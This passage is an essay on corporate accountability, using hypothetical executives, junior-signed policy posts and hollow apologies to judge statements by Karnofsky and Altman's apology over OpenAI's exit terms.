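Suppose a chief executive announces that the company has dropped a safety test and adds, "I take full responsibility." A year later the test turns out to have been important. The chief executive still has the same job, pay and authority over the next change, and considers the matter closed because they took responsibility at the time. Readers can spot this kind of responsibility without consequence early by asking what the speaker will do if the decision proves wrong. Karnofsky's claim has this weakness, though he did answer questions about his reasons, which the imaginary executive might not.

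A junior employee's name can also hide a senior person's decision. Imagine a company that publishes a post by a policy analyst on why it loosened its security rules. The post is accurate, since the analyst did write the new text, but it doesn't mention that the chief executive asked for the change to save money. Reporters send their questions to the analyst, who can't answer for the chief executive. It is a warning sign when the signer couldn't have stopped the change and the post doesn't name anyone who approved it. Anyone whose employer asks them to write such a post should ask for the approver's name to appear next to theirs, and should keep a copy of the employer's request. Karnofsky was far from junior, but his post doesn't name the approvers either.

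Some apologies change nothing. A company that says "We're sorry that our earlier policy caused confusion" regrets how people read the policy, and can still write the next one the same way. Altman's apology for OpenAI's exit terms was better in this respect, because most former employees could soon speak without fearing for their equity. One way to check an apology is to ask the people it was meant for, a month later, what they can do now that they couldn't do before.
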